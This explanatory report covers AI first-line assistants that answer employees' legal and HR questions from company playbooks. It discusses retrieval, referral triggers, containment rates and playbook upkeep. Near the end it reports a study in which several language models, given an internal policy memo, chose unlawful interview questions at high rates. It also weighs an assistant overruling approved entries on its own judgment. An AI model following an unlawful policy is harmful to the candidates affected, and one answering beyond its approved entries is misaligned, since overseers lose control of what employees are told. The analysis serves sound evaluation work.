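# AI first-line legal advice inside organisations: playbooks, human checks and wrong routing

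## What does an AI legal first line do inside a company?

An AI legal first line is a software assistant that receives employees' questions about contracts and employment terms before any lawyer or human resources (HR) specialist sees them. It answers routine questions and refers the rest to a person, a step the industry also calls escalation. Vendors sell these first-line assistants as a "legal front door", "AI intake" or an HR agent. Their answers are supposed to come from a playbook, the approved set of positions, answers, limits and referral rules that people maintain and the assistants must follow.

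### The desks behind the assistant

Without an assistant, two departments take these questions. In-house counsel are lawyers employed by the organisation. They draft and negotiate its contracts, handle its disputes and hire outside law firms when a matter is too big or too specialised. Their client is the organisation, not the employee asking, which matters when the two want different things. The HR help desk handles questions about pay, leave, benefits, hours and letters confirming employment. The same subject can fall to either department. HR can look up an employee's notice period, for example, but a dispute about it is a legal matter.

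Many of the questions repeat. Employees ask how much notice they have to give, whether they can carry leave into next year, and whether they may take a weekend job or sit on a charity's board. They ask whether they need a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that binds the parties to keep information secret, before they show a supplier the company's plans. When a customer wants to raise the liability cap, the most that one side can owe the other if things go wrong, they ask how much of an increase they can accept. These questions suit a playbook because someone in the company has usually answered each of them before, and the answer depends on a few facts about the employee or the contract.

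### Why companies want a first line

Companies usually introduce an AI legal first line because of workload. The 2026 industry report from the Corporate Legal Operations Consortium (CLOC), an association for people who run legal departments, describes rising demand and flat hiring. In a year, the share of departments expecting to spend more on outside law firms fell from 58% to 37%, and the share expecting a larger internal budget fell from 65% to 47%. Lexpert's *CLOC finds legal department structural productivity gap, with demand outpacing resources* reports that the figures come from 135 legal departments at organisations with median revenues of US$13 billion, so they describe very large companies. The growth in work came from regulatory compliance (63%) and cybersecurity (58%). The survey therefore supports the claim that company lawyers are short of time, but it doesn't show whether employees'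 routine questions take up that time.

The British law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *The rise of AI-generated work for legal teams* that AI has increased the number of legal questions, because anyone can now produce a well-formed query or a contract mark-up in minutes. It recommends sorting requests before they reach a lawyer. Low-risk matters would stay with the business through self-service, strategic work would go to the in-house team, and high-volume routine work would go to outside providers. The firm draws on its own experience, gives no counts, and sells help with setting up such arrangements.

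Legal Reader's *In-House Legal Teams Are Using AI to Cut Law Firm Spend* reports that 72% of the 300 in-house legal professionals in a 2026 survey by Everlaw, a legal software company, were concerned about non-lawyers relying on generative AI for legal guidance. That concern is at least as good an argument for a company first line as against one, because employees without one can still ask a public chatbot, which doesn't have the company's playbook.

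### One question, step by step

This example uses an invented company and invented numbers to illustrate the process. The company has 6,000 employees in England, Germany and California, who ask its first-line assistant 2,000 questions a month, or on average one question per employee every three months. The assistant answers 1,500 of these directly and refers the other 500 to a person.

One of the 2,000 messages reads: "I start parental leave in October. Do I lose the holiday I have not taken?" Suppose the person asking works in the German office on a permanent contract.

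The assistant first establishes who is asking. The message doesn't mention a country or contract type, but the employee has logged in, so the assistant can get both from the HR system. Jurisdiction, the country or state whose law governs the contract, matters most here, because employees in different offices could send the same message and need different answers. Contract type matters next, since a fixed-term employee may be in a different position from a permanent one. For a question about a commercial contract, the assistant would need to know the type of contract, the other party and the governing law. Real systems get these facts by connecting to the company's records. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* describes how AskHR, the company's internal HR assistant, links to the personnel and finance systems Workday and SAP, so that its answers about payslips or sickness match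 payroll data and local policy.

Next the assistant classifies the question. At IBM, language models sort each message into an HR domain, such as benefits or payroll, and the system then either starts a task or generates a reply. Jon Lester, IBM's vice president for HR technology, said in an interview that IBM has 27 domains (UNLEASH's *IBM*, 2026). IBM gave each domain its own language model to reach what he called 90% compliance, though he didn't define the term. He said the top-level model, which picks the domain, took a while to set up.

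The parental leave question shows why, because it belongs to two subjects at once. If a classifier files it under "holiday", the assistant will give the company's ordinary rule on carrying days over, which may well be that employees lose any days they haven't used by a certain date. The employee needs the rule on how parental leave affects holiday. In England, people also use "parental leave" loosely for maternity leave, shared parental leave and a separate kind of unpaid leave, so the assistant should ask which one the employee means before going on. Checkbox (2026), a vendor of legal intake software, describes an assistant that asks the employee a few qualifying questions before it acts.

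Next, the system finds relevant passages in a document store, and a large language model, the type of software behind modern chatbots, writes its answer from them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is the standard remedy for gaps in what the model learned in training. The model was trained on a great deal of general text about employment law, but that text doesn't include the company's own rules, and what the model writes about German leave may be out of date.

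In its common form the technique works by turning text into numbers. A program converts every passage in the store into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the question in the same way. The system then scores each passage p against the question q, often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

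The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are barely related. The system copies the best-scoring passages into the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The company can change a rule by editing the document, without retraining the model.

A high score means a passage is about the same topic as the question, but the passage may not apply to the person asking. The English, German and Californian rules on leave and holiday share most of their vocabulary, so they will score nearly alike, and the German employee could easily get the English rule. A carefully designed system therefore removes every passage for the wrong country or contract type before ranking the rest, which is one reason the identification step comes first.

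Retrieval also depends on documents that a machine can process. When IBM first tried to load its 7,000 policies, only half of them could be loaded, Lester told UNLEASH. The company then built a template that every policy document must follow. A playbook is more structured than a collection of policies. Each entry covers one kind of question and includes its conditions, owner and review date.

For the German employee, the system retrieves the German entry on holiday and parental leave. Under that entry, employees who have holiday left when their leave begins can use it after they return, until the end of the following year. It also reduces the year's holiday by one twelfth for each full calendar month of leave. Under the English entry, days that the leave prevented someone from taking move into the next holiday year. Under the Californian entry, employees keep the vacation they have earned,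 but a cap limits how much they can build up. All three entries are simplified and, like the company, invented, so nobody should use them as a guide to the law.

Once it has found the entry, the assistant checks for referral triggers, which are stated facts or circumstances that oblige it to refer the question. This check doesn't need AI. Lewis Silkin suggests a short intake form with a few trigger questions, which routes requests by type, risk or value. For the German entry, the triggers might be a contract that ends during the leave, a notice of dismissal, a plan to work part-time while on leave, or a disagreement with a manager. The HR record shows a permanent contract, and the employee mentions none of the other three, so the assistant carries on. If the employee had added "because my manager says I will", the same question would have become a dispute and should have gone to a person.

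Triggers cover only circumstances that someone anticipated. A well-built assistant can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer when it lacks the facts, the authority or enough certainty.

The model then writes the answer. A good one would tell the employee that they can use the untaken days until the end of the year after they return, and that the company reduces this year's holiday by a twelfth for each full month away. With 30 days a year and leave from 1 October through December, the reduction is 7.5 days, which leaves 22.5. A bare "no" would be accurate about the carry-over but would mislead someone who had counted on all 30. The answer should end by citing the German entry and its review date, so that anyone can check the answer against it.

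### Three ways of releasing an answer

A draft now exists, and the company has to have decided beforehand what happens to it.

The assistant can give a direct answer, which goes to the employee without a person checking it first. In the invented company, the parental leave question gets a direct answer because it matches an entry and sets off no trigger. The other questions among the 1,500 also get direct answers.

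In approval mode, the assistant drafts an answer and a person approves, edits or rejects it before the employee sees it. Slack, whose workplace messaging software many of these tools run on, describes one such product, Wordsmith. An employee asks a legal question in a Slack channel, Wordsmith drafts a reply, and the legal team can approve it, edit it or reassign it to someone else. Slack presents this as a way to begin, with lawyers watching how the assistant applies their playbook before they decide which kinds of question are ready for more automation. Approval takes up a person's time on every question, whereas direct answers do so only when something goes wrong. The invented company has no approval mode yet. If it introduced one for questions about leave, those questions would come out of the 1,500.

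The third way is referral, where a person handles the question and the assistant gives the employee no answer. If the assistant passes on the facts it has collected, the specialist does not have to start again. Checkbox, for example, advertises that a structured request will be waiting for the attorney in the morning. Referral also requires the right specialists. According to HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*, IBM reorganised its experts around employees' problems instead of the traditional HR specialisms, so a manager who consults AskHR about a low-performing employee may be referred to an expert in creating learning plans.

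The assistant should log every question, however it is handled. The record should include the question as the employee typed it, the facts from the HR system, the playbook entry and its version, the triggers checked, the answer, and the name of anyone who approved it. If the German entry later turns out to be wrong, the company can use these records to find everyone who relied on it. Vendors also use the log to improve answers. At Checkbox, an attorney who spots a bad reply can rewrite it in the dashboard, and the corrected version appears the next time someone asks a similar question. This is quick, but it also means that one lawyer's possibly rushed edit becomes the company's position for everyone who asks later.

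### The containment rate

The containment rate, which vendors also call deflection, is the share of questions closed without a person. It comes from the same log and is the number vendors quote most readily. For the invented company, it is 1,500 divided by 2,000, or 75%.

This rate is appealing because a computer can calculate it every day without an expert checking whether the answers were right, and because raising it directly saves staff time. If the invented company raised its rate from 75% to 94%, its specialists would receive 120 questions a month instead of 500.

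IBM reports 94% as the containment rate for "common questions" put to AskHR, but its sales page, *watsonx Orchestrate handles 94% of our common HR tasks*, presents the figure as a 94% cut in HR workloads. IBM iX, the company's design agency, applies it to all inquiries. *How IBM transformed global HR with AI-ready content management*, by IBM's supplier OpenText, describes it as most employee questions being answered without manual HR support.

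The 94% figure covers only common questions. If those made up 80% of employees' questions, and the assistant contained none of the others, it would contain about 75% of all questions. Workload would fall by less than that, because the remaining questions take the longest. *Purpose of these notes*, a lecturer's notes for a class on the case, points out that IBM decides for itself what counts as contained. A wrong answer that nobody challenges is counted as contained, just as a right one is.

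### Who runs such systems

AskHR is the largest deployment with a public history, and nearly all of that history comes from IBM, which sells the software it runs on. IBM writes in *AskHR* that it first built a separate chatbot for each HR subject. Once it had 25, employees could not tell which one to ask, so IBM merged them behind a single interface. Few people used it. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief human resources officer, told Fortune (2024) that "nobody used it."

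So IBM told its 21,000 first-line managers that they would no longer have dedicated HR support, and it shut down the global HR email address and phone number. Fortune reports that satisfaction with HR was +19 before the change. Over the following year it fell to −35, on what IBM describes as a scale from −100 to +100, and it later rose to +74. IBM credits the recovery to automation of repeatable tasks, generative AI, and changes that let managers reach a live expert faster. The last of these matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because it means that part of the improvement came from better access to people. IBM also writes that it would start with a pilot if it did this again.

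IBM says AskHR handles more than 2.1 million conversations a year. IBM has a little over 300,000 employees, so that is about seven conversations per employee, compared with four in the invented company. The system automates around 80 tasks, such as vacation requests and employment letters. IBM also reports 75% fewer support tickets since 2016 and a 40% reduction in HR operating costs over four years, to which AskHR contributed. No outsider has published a check of these figures. The drop in tickets is also hard to interpret, because AskHR answered some of the missing questions but people may have stopped asking others once the phone line was gone.

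Salesforce, the business software company that owns Slack, has built a narrower assistant. Its legal and corporate affairs team handles hundreds of thousands of requests a year, and colleagues in Technology and Products can bring theirs to the assistant in Slack. Depending on the query, it sends them to an existing legal channel, prompts them to submit a case, works out whether a new feature needs a legal review, or takes them through the intake process for a partnership. Most of this is classification and routing. The team still plans to add self-service for non-disclosure agreements, the sort of question a playbook could settle. The company describes 18 months of manual testing of its legal agents and reports that every deployment its testing lead supported has launched successfully, but a successful launch doesn't show that an agent's answers are correct.

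Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, said in December 2025 that its legal team keeps a lawyer at the end of each process. Employees who want to consult on the side or join a nonprofit board fill in a form. Claude compares it with the conflict-of-interest policy, asks for more information if needed, and sends a recommended outcome to the lawyers for approval. Marketing staff paste drafts into a second tool, where Claude flags possible problems, such as a missing trademark symbol or a doubtful statistic, as low, medium or high risk. The marketer sees these flags before a lawyer reads the draft. Anthropic reports that turnaround on these reviews fell from two or three days to 24 hours.

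Of the three companies, only IBM describes answering employees directly on a large scale, and only for HR questions. Salesforce mostly uses AI for routing, and Anthropic mostly uses it for drafting. The assistant in the invented company, which answers employment and contract questions directly from a playbook, is closer to what vendors now sell than to anything the Salesforce and Anthropic legal departments report running. More vendors are entering the market, including Harvey, until now known for software that lawyers use, which launched Intake in October 2026 to connect employees with legal expertise (Taylor, 2026, *Harvey’s answer to growing in-house legal demand*).

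### Tools for employees and tools for lawyers

Harvey's move extends legal AI from lawyers to other employees, two groups that most statistics on legal AI don't clearly separate. Nearly all of the well-known products serve lawyers. The research firm Gartner (2026) names Harvey, Legora, GC AI and Thomson Reuters CoCounsel, and lists uses for such platforms ranging from legal research to contract review in which lawyers control every proposed edit. Microsoft's Legal Agent, which analyses documents and drafts changes to contracts, also appears to serve lawyers, judging by the description in PYMNTS's *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* (2026). Anthropic's lawyers use Claude in this way for their own work. In Legal Business' *‘I absolutely rely on Claude’*, Mark Pike, one of those lawyers, said that a privacy impact assessment that used to take two to three hours now takes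 20 minutes, with a person reviewing the analysis.

Some tools for professionals cover the same questions that employees ask. Mondaq's *Introducing Delphius* describes Delphius, a tool that answers day-to-day employment law questions for more than 50 countries and names a local lawyer for follow-up. Its users are HR staff, in-house lawyers and compliance teams. An HR specialist could ask it the parental leave question, read the reply with some knowledge of the subject, and then write to the employee.

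Lawyers are better placed than employees to notice a mistake. A German employment lawyer who gets the English carry-over rule will probably see at once that something is off, but an employee about to go on parental leave has no reason to doubt it and may plan the next year around it. A high success rate among lawyers is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is as a first line.

The 2026 surveys cover in-house lawyers' use of AI in their own work. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) found that 86% of its 300 American respondents use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. Only 37% use it extensively, and another 49% use it for selected tasks. Pasternak's *New Research* (2026), written for Everlaw, reports that 54% already send less work to law firms. A survey by Axiom, which supplies lawyers on demand, found higher adoption but similarly limited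 wide use. In that survey, 96% of in-house teams had adopted AI in some capacity and 31% had begun to implement it widely, according to Global Legal Post's *Majority of in-house legal teams still stuck in pilot phase*.

Both of those companies sell to legal departments. The Association of Corporate Counsel, a membership body for in-house lawyers, is more independent, and its figure is close to theirs. Law360's *What In-House Candidates Want To Know About Cos.' AI Plans* reports it as 85% of legal departments deploying AI. Since the sellers and the professional body agree, it is fairly safe to believe that most company lawyers now use AI for something.

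Construction SuperConference's *AI Adoption Doubles in Corporate Legal Departments* does not report how many general counsel let an AI assistant answer their colleagues. The closest clue is its list of tasks from a survey of general counsel by the consultancy FTI Technology, in which 83% were using AI or experimenting with it to summarise documents, 63% to identify contract clauses, 53% for transcription, 40% to analyse foreign-language material and 37% for first-pass review. A lawyer does all five tasks at a desk with the output in front of them.

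Gartner predicts that by 2029, 60% of legal departments will use AI-driven intake that captures every request and answers half of them without a person. It gives no figure for how many do so today. The predicted containment rate of 50% is well below IBM's 94% and also below the invented company's 75%, so that company's assistant would be ambitious for a legal department but modest for an HR desk.

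## What goes into the playbook, and who keeps it correct?

A mistake in the playbook reaches every employee who gets a direct answer. Most companies keep their playbooks private, partly because a customer who read one would know how much the company will concede in a negotiation. Anthropic, however, has published the files behind its legal plugins, which are installable packages of instructions and data connections for Claude. It released the first plugin early in 2026, and its *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) announced 12 more in May. Several online directories carry copies of the files, which may be older than Anthropic's versions.

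Anyone can inspect these files, so they make a good example. But they are a vendor's design, and they include no measurements of how often the answers are correct. Anthropic also wrote them mainly for legal teams, and its product page, *Legal*, advises that licensed attorneys review all outputs. When an employee gets an answer directly, no attorney reviews it, so the playbook entry has to contain what a lawyer would otherwise add from memory.

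### An entry, field by field

The fullest format for an entry is in Anthropic's *Canned Responses Skill*, a file of instructions for answering routine legal inquiries from templates. It covers people's requests to see the data a company holds on them, questions from suppliers, non-disclosure agreements and a few other subjects. It doesn't cover employment terms, but the format suits them well enough. The example below uses it for the invented company's German entry on holiday and parental leave.

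| Field | Invented German entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | An employee of the German office asks what happens to untaken holiday when parental leave begins |
| Conditions against use | The contract ends during the leave; notice of dismissal; a plan to work part-time during the leave; a disagreement with a manager |
| Required variables | Office, contract type, days of holiday a year, days taken, first and last day of leave |
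| Answer text | The approved wording, with blanks for the variables |
| Follow-up actions | Send the employee the link to their holiday balance |
| Approver | The company's German employment lawyer |
| Version and last review | Version 3, 12 January 2026 |

The use case should be narrow. If this entry covered "holiday" in general, the assistant would also apply it to someone who is off sick, and the rule may be different for them.

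The conditions against use are the entry's referral triggers. Anthropic supplies eight that apply to every category, including possible litigation, a question from a regulator, and a reply that could create a binding legal commitment. That last trigger works for a lawyer, who can judge which commitments matter. An assistant applying it literally would withhold most answers about employment terms, because an employee may well hold the company to what it told them about their holiday. Anthropic warns in the same file that vague triggers are not useful. "The contract ends during the leave" is a good trigger because software can check it against the HR record. "A disagreement with a manager" is harder to apply, since the assistant has to detect one from the employee's wording, and someone has to decide how likely a disagreement must be before the assistant refers the question.

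If a trigger applies, Anthropic has the model stop, name the trigger, explain why it matters, recommend who should take over, and offer a draft marked for counsel only. For a first-line assistant, a company should change the last step so that the draft goes to the specialist with the referral, because an employee who sees it will probably treat it as the answer, whatever the label.

The required variables are blanks in a template, and a lawyer who finds one empty will look up the missing fact. When the assistant answers directly, the variables work better as a list of facts it must have before it replies. If the HR record doesn't show how many days of leave the employee has taken, the assistant can ask, or explain the rule without calculating a balance, but it shouldn't guess.

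The version number connects the entry to the log. The last review date only shows when someone last checked the text, so an entry also needs a date for its next review. I would add three more fields that Anthropic's template format lacks: the country, the legal source for each part of the answer, and an owner. The owner is responsible for the text after the approver has signed it off, even if the approver leaves the company.

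### The liability-cap entry and its gap

Contract positions look easier to write down because they are numbers. The sample playbook in Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin* covers limitation of liability in three lines. The standard position is a mutual cap, which protects both sides, at 12 months of fees. The company can agree to anything from 6 to 24 months without referring the matter upwards. Uncapped liability or the inclusion of consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost profits, triggers a referral.

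Suppose the invented company sells a service for £10,000 a month. Three customers each ask a salesperson for a higher cap, and the salespeople pass the requests to the assistant.

| Customer asks for | Most the company could owe | Sample entry, read alone | Entry with the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months of fees | £180,000 | Accept | Offer 12 months, then accept 18 |
| 36 months of fees | £360,000 | No instruction | Refer |
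| No cap | No limit | Refer | Refer |

The 36-month request is outside the acceptable range but doesn't match a trigger, because it isn't uncapped. A lawyer would see at once that it needs a decision. A model might also flag it, but it might instead let the request through because no trigger applies, or propose 24 months as a compromise that nobody approved.

Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill*, a separate file, partly closes the gap. It sorts clauses into green (accept), yellow (negotiate) and red (refer), and red includes anything outside the acceptable range. With that rule loaded, the assistant should refer the 36-month request. But green includes any clause that is better than the standard position, and the file gives an 18-month cap as an example because a higher cap is better for the customer. By that logic, a buyer could class a 36-month cap as both green, because it is favourable,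 and red, because it is out of range.

Whether the company is buying or selling therefore has to be a required input. *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, the description of Anthropic's later plugin for commercial contracts, provides for separate sales and purchasing playbooks because nearly every position is reversed between the two. It also notes that the plugin assumes the user is the customer in most reviews. A salesperson who doesn't correct that assumption could be told that a clause is acceptable when it triples the company's exposure.

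The risk also depends on more than the number of months. Anthropic's other points to check include whether the cap applies per claim, per year or in total, and which liabilities fall outside it. If the company agrees to the customer's request for 18 months of fees per claim, three claims could cost it 54 months of fees, or £540,000. The phrase "fees paid/payable" in the sample entry is also ambiguous. Three months into the contract, it could mean the £30,000 the customer has paid or the £120,000 payable over a full year.

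A complete entry covers every possible request. For a total cap of c months of fees, with the company as the supplier, it could read:

- 6 ≤ c ≤ 12: accept.
- 12 < c ≤ 24: offer 12, then accept.
- Anything else, including no cap, a cap per claim, or a figure the assistant can't convert into months: refer.

The last line matters most because it makes referral the default. If the drafter forgot a case, a lawyer spends a few minutes on it rather than leaving the decision to the model.

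### One question, three countries

The parental leave question must be handled differently because one text can't serve all three offices. The holiday entries are still invented examples, not statements of the law.

For example, three employees, one in each office, each get 30 days of holiday a year and have taken 15. All three are away from October through December 2026 and return on 1 January 2027. The holiday year is the calendar year.

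The German employee's 30 days fall to 22.5, as before, which leaves 7.5 to use by the end of 2028. The English entry has no reduction, so the employee there has 15 days left, but they carry over only into the next holiday year and expire at the end of 2027. In California, vacation builds up month by month. If it stops building up during the leave, the employee has earned 22.5 days by the end of September and has 7.5 left. These do not expire, but the balance stops growing once it reaches the cap.

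Now suppose the company writes one global answer from the German entry, saying that employees keep their untaken days and can use them until the end of the year after they return. The English employee saves her 15 days for a long trip in 2028 and loses them all on 31 December 2027. The Californian hurries to meet a deadline that doesn't exist and isn't told about the cap. A vaguer answer, such as "you won't lose your holiday", would be true for all three on the day they asked but leave each of them without the date or limit they need.

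*Policy drafting* (2026), an Anthropic file copied in the skills.sh directory, suggests a better structure. It describes a core policy with supplements for states that require different rules, since a policy that is right for California may be wrong in Texas. In a playbook, the core would cover what is common to all offices, such as how to find a holiday balance, and each country would have its own supplement. The structure is weakest where a country has no supplement. If the company hires someone in Spain before writing one, the assistant must refer that employee's question instead of answering from the core text.

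Even within one country, several documents may apply to the same employee. Statute usually comes first and sets a minimum that the other documents can improve on but not undercut. Next comes any collective agreement, which an employer or employers' association makes with a trade union, then the individual contract, and then the handbook, which the employer writes alone. A lower document normally prevails where it gives the employee more. But some statutes let a collective agreement depart from them, and countries differ on whom such an agreement binds and whether a handbook forms part of the contract, so a local lawyer has to confirm the order for each office.

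Suppose the German employee's contract gives her 30 days, a collective agreement that covers her gives 32, and the global handbook cancels untaken holiday on 31 December. Suppose also that the German carry-over rule is statutory, so the handbook's deadline doesn't apply to her. The collective agreement's 32 days replace the contract's 30. The reduction for three months is then 8 days, which leaves 24 for the year, compared with 22.5 under the contract alone. An assistant that retrieved only her contract would give her a figure 1.5 days too low, even if it quoted the contract accurately.

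An entry should therefore record the source of each part of its answer. If the union negotiates 33 days next year, the owner can search for every entry that depends on the collective agreement.

### Storing the rule or looking it up

The holiday entries store a legal rule in the playbook, and the rule may later change. By contrast, the skills in Anthropic's employment plugin intentionally store no substantive legal rules, such as salary thresholds or deadlines for final pay, according to the plugin's description, *Employment Counsel Plugin*. The model researches and cites each rule when someone asks.

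The procedure is in *wage-hour-qa*, the plugin's file for questions about pay, hours and leave. The model first establishes the country or state. It then searches for the rule currently in force, cites the statute, regulation or case, and notes the effective date and any recent amendment. It tags each citation with its source, so readers can tell whether it came from a legal database, a web search or the model's memory. If the database returns little, the model must report that and stop. It may not fill the gap from the web or from memory without permission, because a lawyer is supposed to decide whether weaker sources are acceptable.

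That stop is a sensible safeguard, but it assumes the reader is a lawyer. An employee can't judge whether an untested web source is good enough on German parental leave, so a first-line assistant has to refer the question when search results are thin. The same goes for another shortcut in *wage-hour-qa*, which lets the model answer for the state with the most employees when the question doesn't specify one. The model has to point out the assumption, but an employee may skip over it.

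The plugin doesn't strictly follow its own principle. *Employment Counsel Plugin* lists final-pay timing among the rules it leaves out, but its closing notes give the final-pay rule for California and New York. Those notes don't distinguish dismissal from resignation, although *wage-hour-qa* requires the model to check whether the deadline differs between them. A stored rule can lose a condition in this way simply because someone wanted to keep it short.

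Other stored rules in the same file earn their place. *wage-hour-qa* includes the formula for unpaid overtime under US federal law, because two mistakes in that calculation are common. Take someone who worked 50 hours in a week, 10 of them overtime, and received $20 for every hour plus a $100 attendance bonus, but no overtime premium:

regular rate = ($1,000 + $100) / 50 = $22

premium owed = 0.5 × $22 × 10 = $110

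Leaving out the bonus gives $100. Multiplying the hourly wage by 1.5 gives $300, which pays the ordinary wage for the overtime hours a second time. A formula that rarely changes and that people often get wrong is a good candidate for the playbook, unlike a salary threshold that a state adjusts every year.

The two methods also fail differently. A stored rule goes out of date without any sign, and then every employee in that country gets the same wrong answer. But the error is in one place, so one correction fixes all future answers, and the company can use the log to find who received the old one. Looked-up rules are more current, but two employees who ask the same question a week apart may get different answers, depending on what the search returned, and nobody has approved either one. The company also can't easily run regression tests (re-running a fixed set of questions with known answers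 after every change) if the source material changes by itself. And a search of public law won't find the company's collective agreement or a handbook rule that is more generous than the statute.

Stored, approved text looks like a better source of direct answers than legal research, which can instead be used to find out when that text needs to change. Anthropic sells a tool for roughly this purpose. Its deployment guide, *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), describes a regulatory plugin that watches official feeds, compares new rules with the organisation's policies and drafts updates for review. With this arrangement, a search that misses something delays an update but doesn't produce an unapproved answer. The preference for stored text rests on how each method fails, because no published comparison of the two in an employee-facing assistant supports it.

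### From first draft to retirement

Someone has to act on those alerts. Anthropic divides a template's life into seven stages: creation, review, publication, use, feedback, update and retirement. It assigns review to the legal team but names no owner for the other six. The invented company might divide the work as follows.

An HR specialist in the German office drafts the holiday entry because she knows how employees phrase the question. A contracts manager drafts the liability-cap entry. Old answers and signed contracts are the obvious material to start from. According to *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, the setup for Anthropic's commercial plugin uses a ten-minute interview and 5 to 10 recently signed agreements, though 20 give a clearer pattern. But signed agreements record what the company conceded, perhaps at the end of a bad quarter, and a draft based on them can turn those concessions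 into policy.

A lawyer qualified in the relevant country then approves the text. The finance director should also approve the liability cap, since the choice between 24 and 36 months of fees depends mostly on how much money the company is prepared to lose. Unfinished entries must not go into use. skills.sh's *review*, a directory copy of the commercial plugin's review command, has the model stop if the playbook still contains placeholders. Anthropic's earlier *Contract Review Skill* lets a review continue without any playbook, using general commercial standards, as long as the result is labelled accordingly. This is too loose for a salesperson, though tolerable for a lawyer.

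The person who runs the assistant publishes the entry after a regression test to check that the new text hasn't changed the answers to other questions. They also remove the old version from the document store, because retrieval may well pick it if both versions stay there.

After publication, the HR specialist is responsible for the German entry and the contracts manager for the liability-cap entry. They review their entries on a fixed date and whenever a law, a company policy or a collective agreement changes. If the playbook has 150 entries and 100 of them need a version for each of the three countries, the company has 350 texts to maintain, and reviewing each one annually means about seven reviews a week. When a law is about to change, the playbook also needs both the old and new versions of an entry for a while, with a clear instruction about which cases each one covers. For example,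 an employee may ask in November about leave that starts in February, when a new rule will apply.

Anthropic's commercial plugin automates one part of this. It logs signed contracts that depart from the playbook and proposes an update once lawyers have overridden a position at least five times in 12 months, according to *Commercial Counsel Plugin*. Under Anthropic's *review-proposals*, an attorney can accept, reject, edit or defer each proposal, and sees the exact change to the text and must confirm it before the software applies it. These steps make updates slower but safer than in Checkbox's arrangement, where one attorney's rewrite becomes the answer to later questions.

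Five overrides are a reason to review a playbook position, but not necessarily to change it. Five in 10 contracts are stronger evidence of a problem than five in 500, and even then the cause may be poor discipline in the sales team more than a poor position. Counting overrides also can't detect a change in the law, because an employee who is given an outdated holiday rule will usually just follow it.

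When a policy ends, the owner proposes retiring its playbook entry and the approver confirms it. The company should archive the entry instead of deleting it, because the log still refers to it and someone may later need to know what an employee read. The company must also remove the entry from the document store that the assistant searches.

### When the playbook itself is unlawful

An organisation can follow all these steps as planned and still publish an unlawful rule. The approver may have misread the statute, or a manager may have insisted on the rule. Anthropic's eight general triggers don't cover this case because they concern the question and its circumstances, not whether the template is lawful. It would be reassuring if the model detected the problem by itself and withheld the rule.

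The closest evidence comes from hiring. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether language models choose lawful questions for job interviews. It is an independent study of a related task and didn't involve answers to employees. Each model had to pick 25 questions for a given job from a bank of 200, of which 50 are unlawful under US federal law, such as "Are you pregnant?". Nine licensed attorneys checked the labels. Three reviewed each unlawful question, and at least two of the three agreed with the label for 48 of the 50. The illegal selection rate is the share of a model's chosen questions that are unlawful, and picking at random would give 25%.

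In March and April 2026, the researchers tested 18 models from seven providers on 20 jobs. Given only a job title, or a title with duties and working conditions, every model stayed at or below 6.6%. The researchers then added internal company memos. One was a policy memo, styled as a numbered internal standard, that required assessing each candidate's health, family obligations, availability on religious holidays and cultural fit. With that memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0% to 63.4%, far above chance, so it was evidently selecting the questions the policy called for. Six of the 18 models exceeded 20%, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero.

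The policy memo and a similar one about insurance requirements had larger effects than a note from the hiring manager or a senior executive. This is a concern for playbooks, because a playbook entry is also an official company rule. Some of the unlawful questions that models picked most often, such as those about childcare arrangements or religious holidays, sound like ordinary planning, and an unlawful rule about leave would probably sound just as ordinary.

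The policy memo also influenced human professionals. Nghiem and colleagues gave the same task to people with HR and hiring experience, whose rate rose from 1.2% with the job duties alone to 11.6% with the memo. Nine of the 18 models did worse than that. The groups were small (around 40 people each), but the increase is large enough to suggest that an HR specialist who checks answers from an unlawful playbook may approve many of the unlawful ones.

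A legal instruction helped both the models and the humans. The strong version named the main federal employment statutes and prohibited selecting questions about race, religion, health and similar characteristics. Under the policy memo, it lowered the models' rates by a median of 10.6 percentage points and brought the human rate down to 1.9%. A one-sentence reminder to comply with employment law lowered the models' rates by about half as much, 5.7 points. Adding the text of the statutes to the strong version made almost no further difference. The researchers tentatively infer that the models may already have had the legal information and needed the instruction to apply it.

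A company would be right to put such an instruction into its assistant, since doing so takes almost no effort. It will probably help less with holiday rules than it did with interview questions. The strong version came close to listing the forbidden answers, and the ban on asking about pregnancy is well known. Whether a German carry-over deadline is a year too short is much less widely known, and a reminder to follow the law can't help if the model lacks the relevant legal information. The study is also limited because it covers only federal law in one country, the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the main test, and they counted a refusal to answer as full compliance.

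If the assistant is allowed to replace entries that appear unlawful, it will sometimes overrule a correct entry because of its own error about the law, and the employee will get an answer that no lawyer has approved. It is safer to have the assistant refer the question whenever an entry appears to conflict with the law, and report the suspected conflict to the entry's owner. The owner can then suspend the entry while a lawyer checks it. If the entry is unlawful, the company has to find the employees who have already relied on it.

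## How often are first-line answers wrong, and in what ways?

The research literature contains no independent error rate for an in-house first-line assistant. A company or consultancy may have published one elsewhere, but the vendors and deploying companies described so far report containment, speed and satisfaction, which don't measure whether the answers were right.

Two studies came close by using HR documents. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) used questions based on the staff handbook of the retailer Lane Crawford, on subjects such as probation, leave and uniforms. But it was testing software that spots errors, so the researchers gave each question the right passage and one correct, one partly correct and one incorrect response, which fixed the share of wrong answers in advance. *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Structured Enterprise and Internal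 Data* (2025) tested retrieval mostly on publicly available HR policies and had people rate the answers on five-point scales. An average rating doesn't show how many employees would have received the wrong notice period.

Any estimate of how often first-line answers are wrong has to come from related settings, mainly tests of legal research tools and general models. In those tests, between 4% and nearly half of answers were faulty, depending on the system, the questions and what the researchers counted as a fault.

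### Seven causes

The examples below come from the invented company, and so do the rules in them.

| Cause | Example | Where the fix lies |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong or outdated | The union has negotiated 33 days of holiday, but the entry still gives 32 | The entry's owner |
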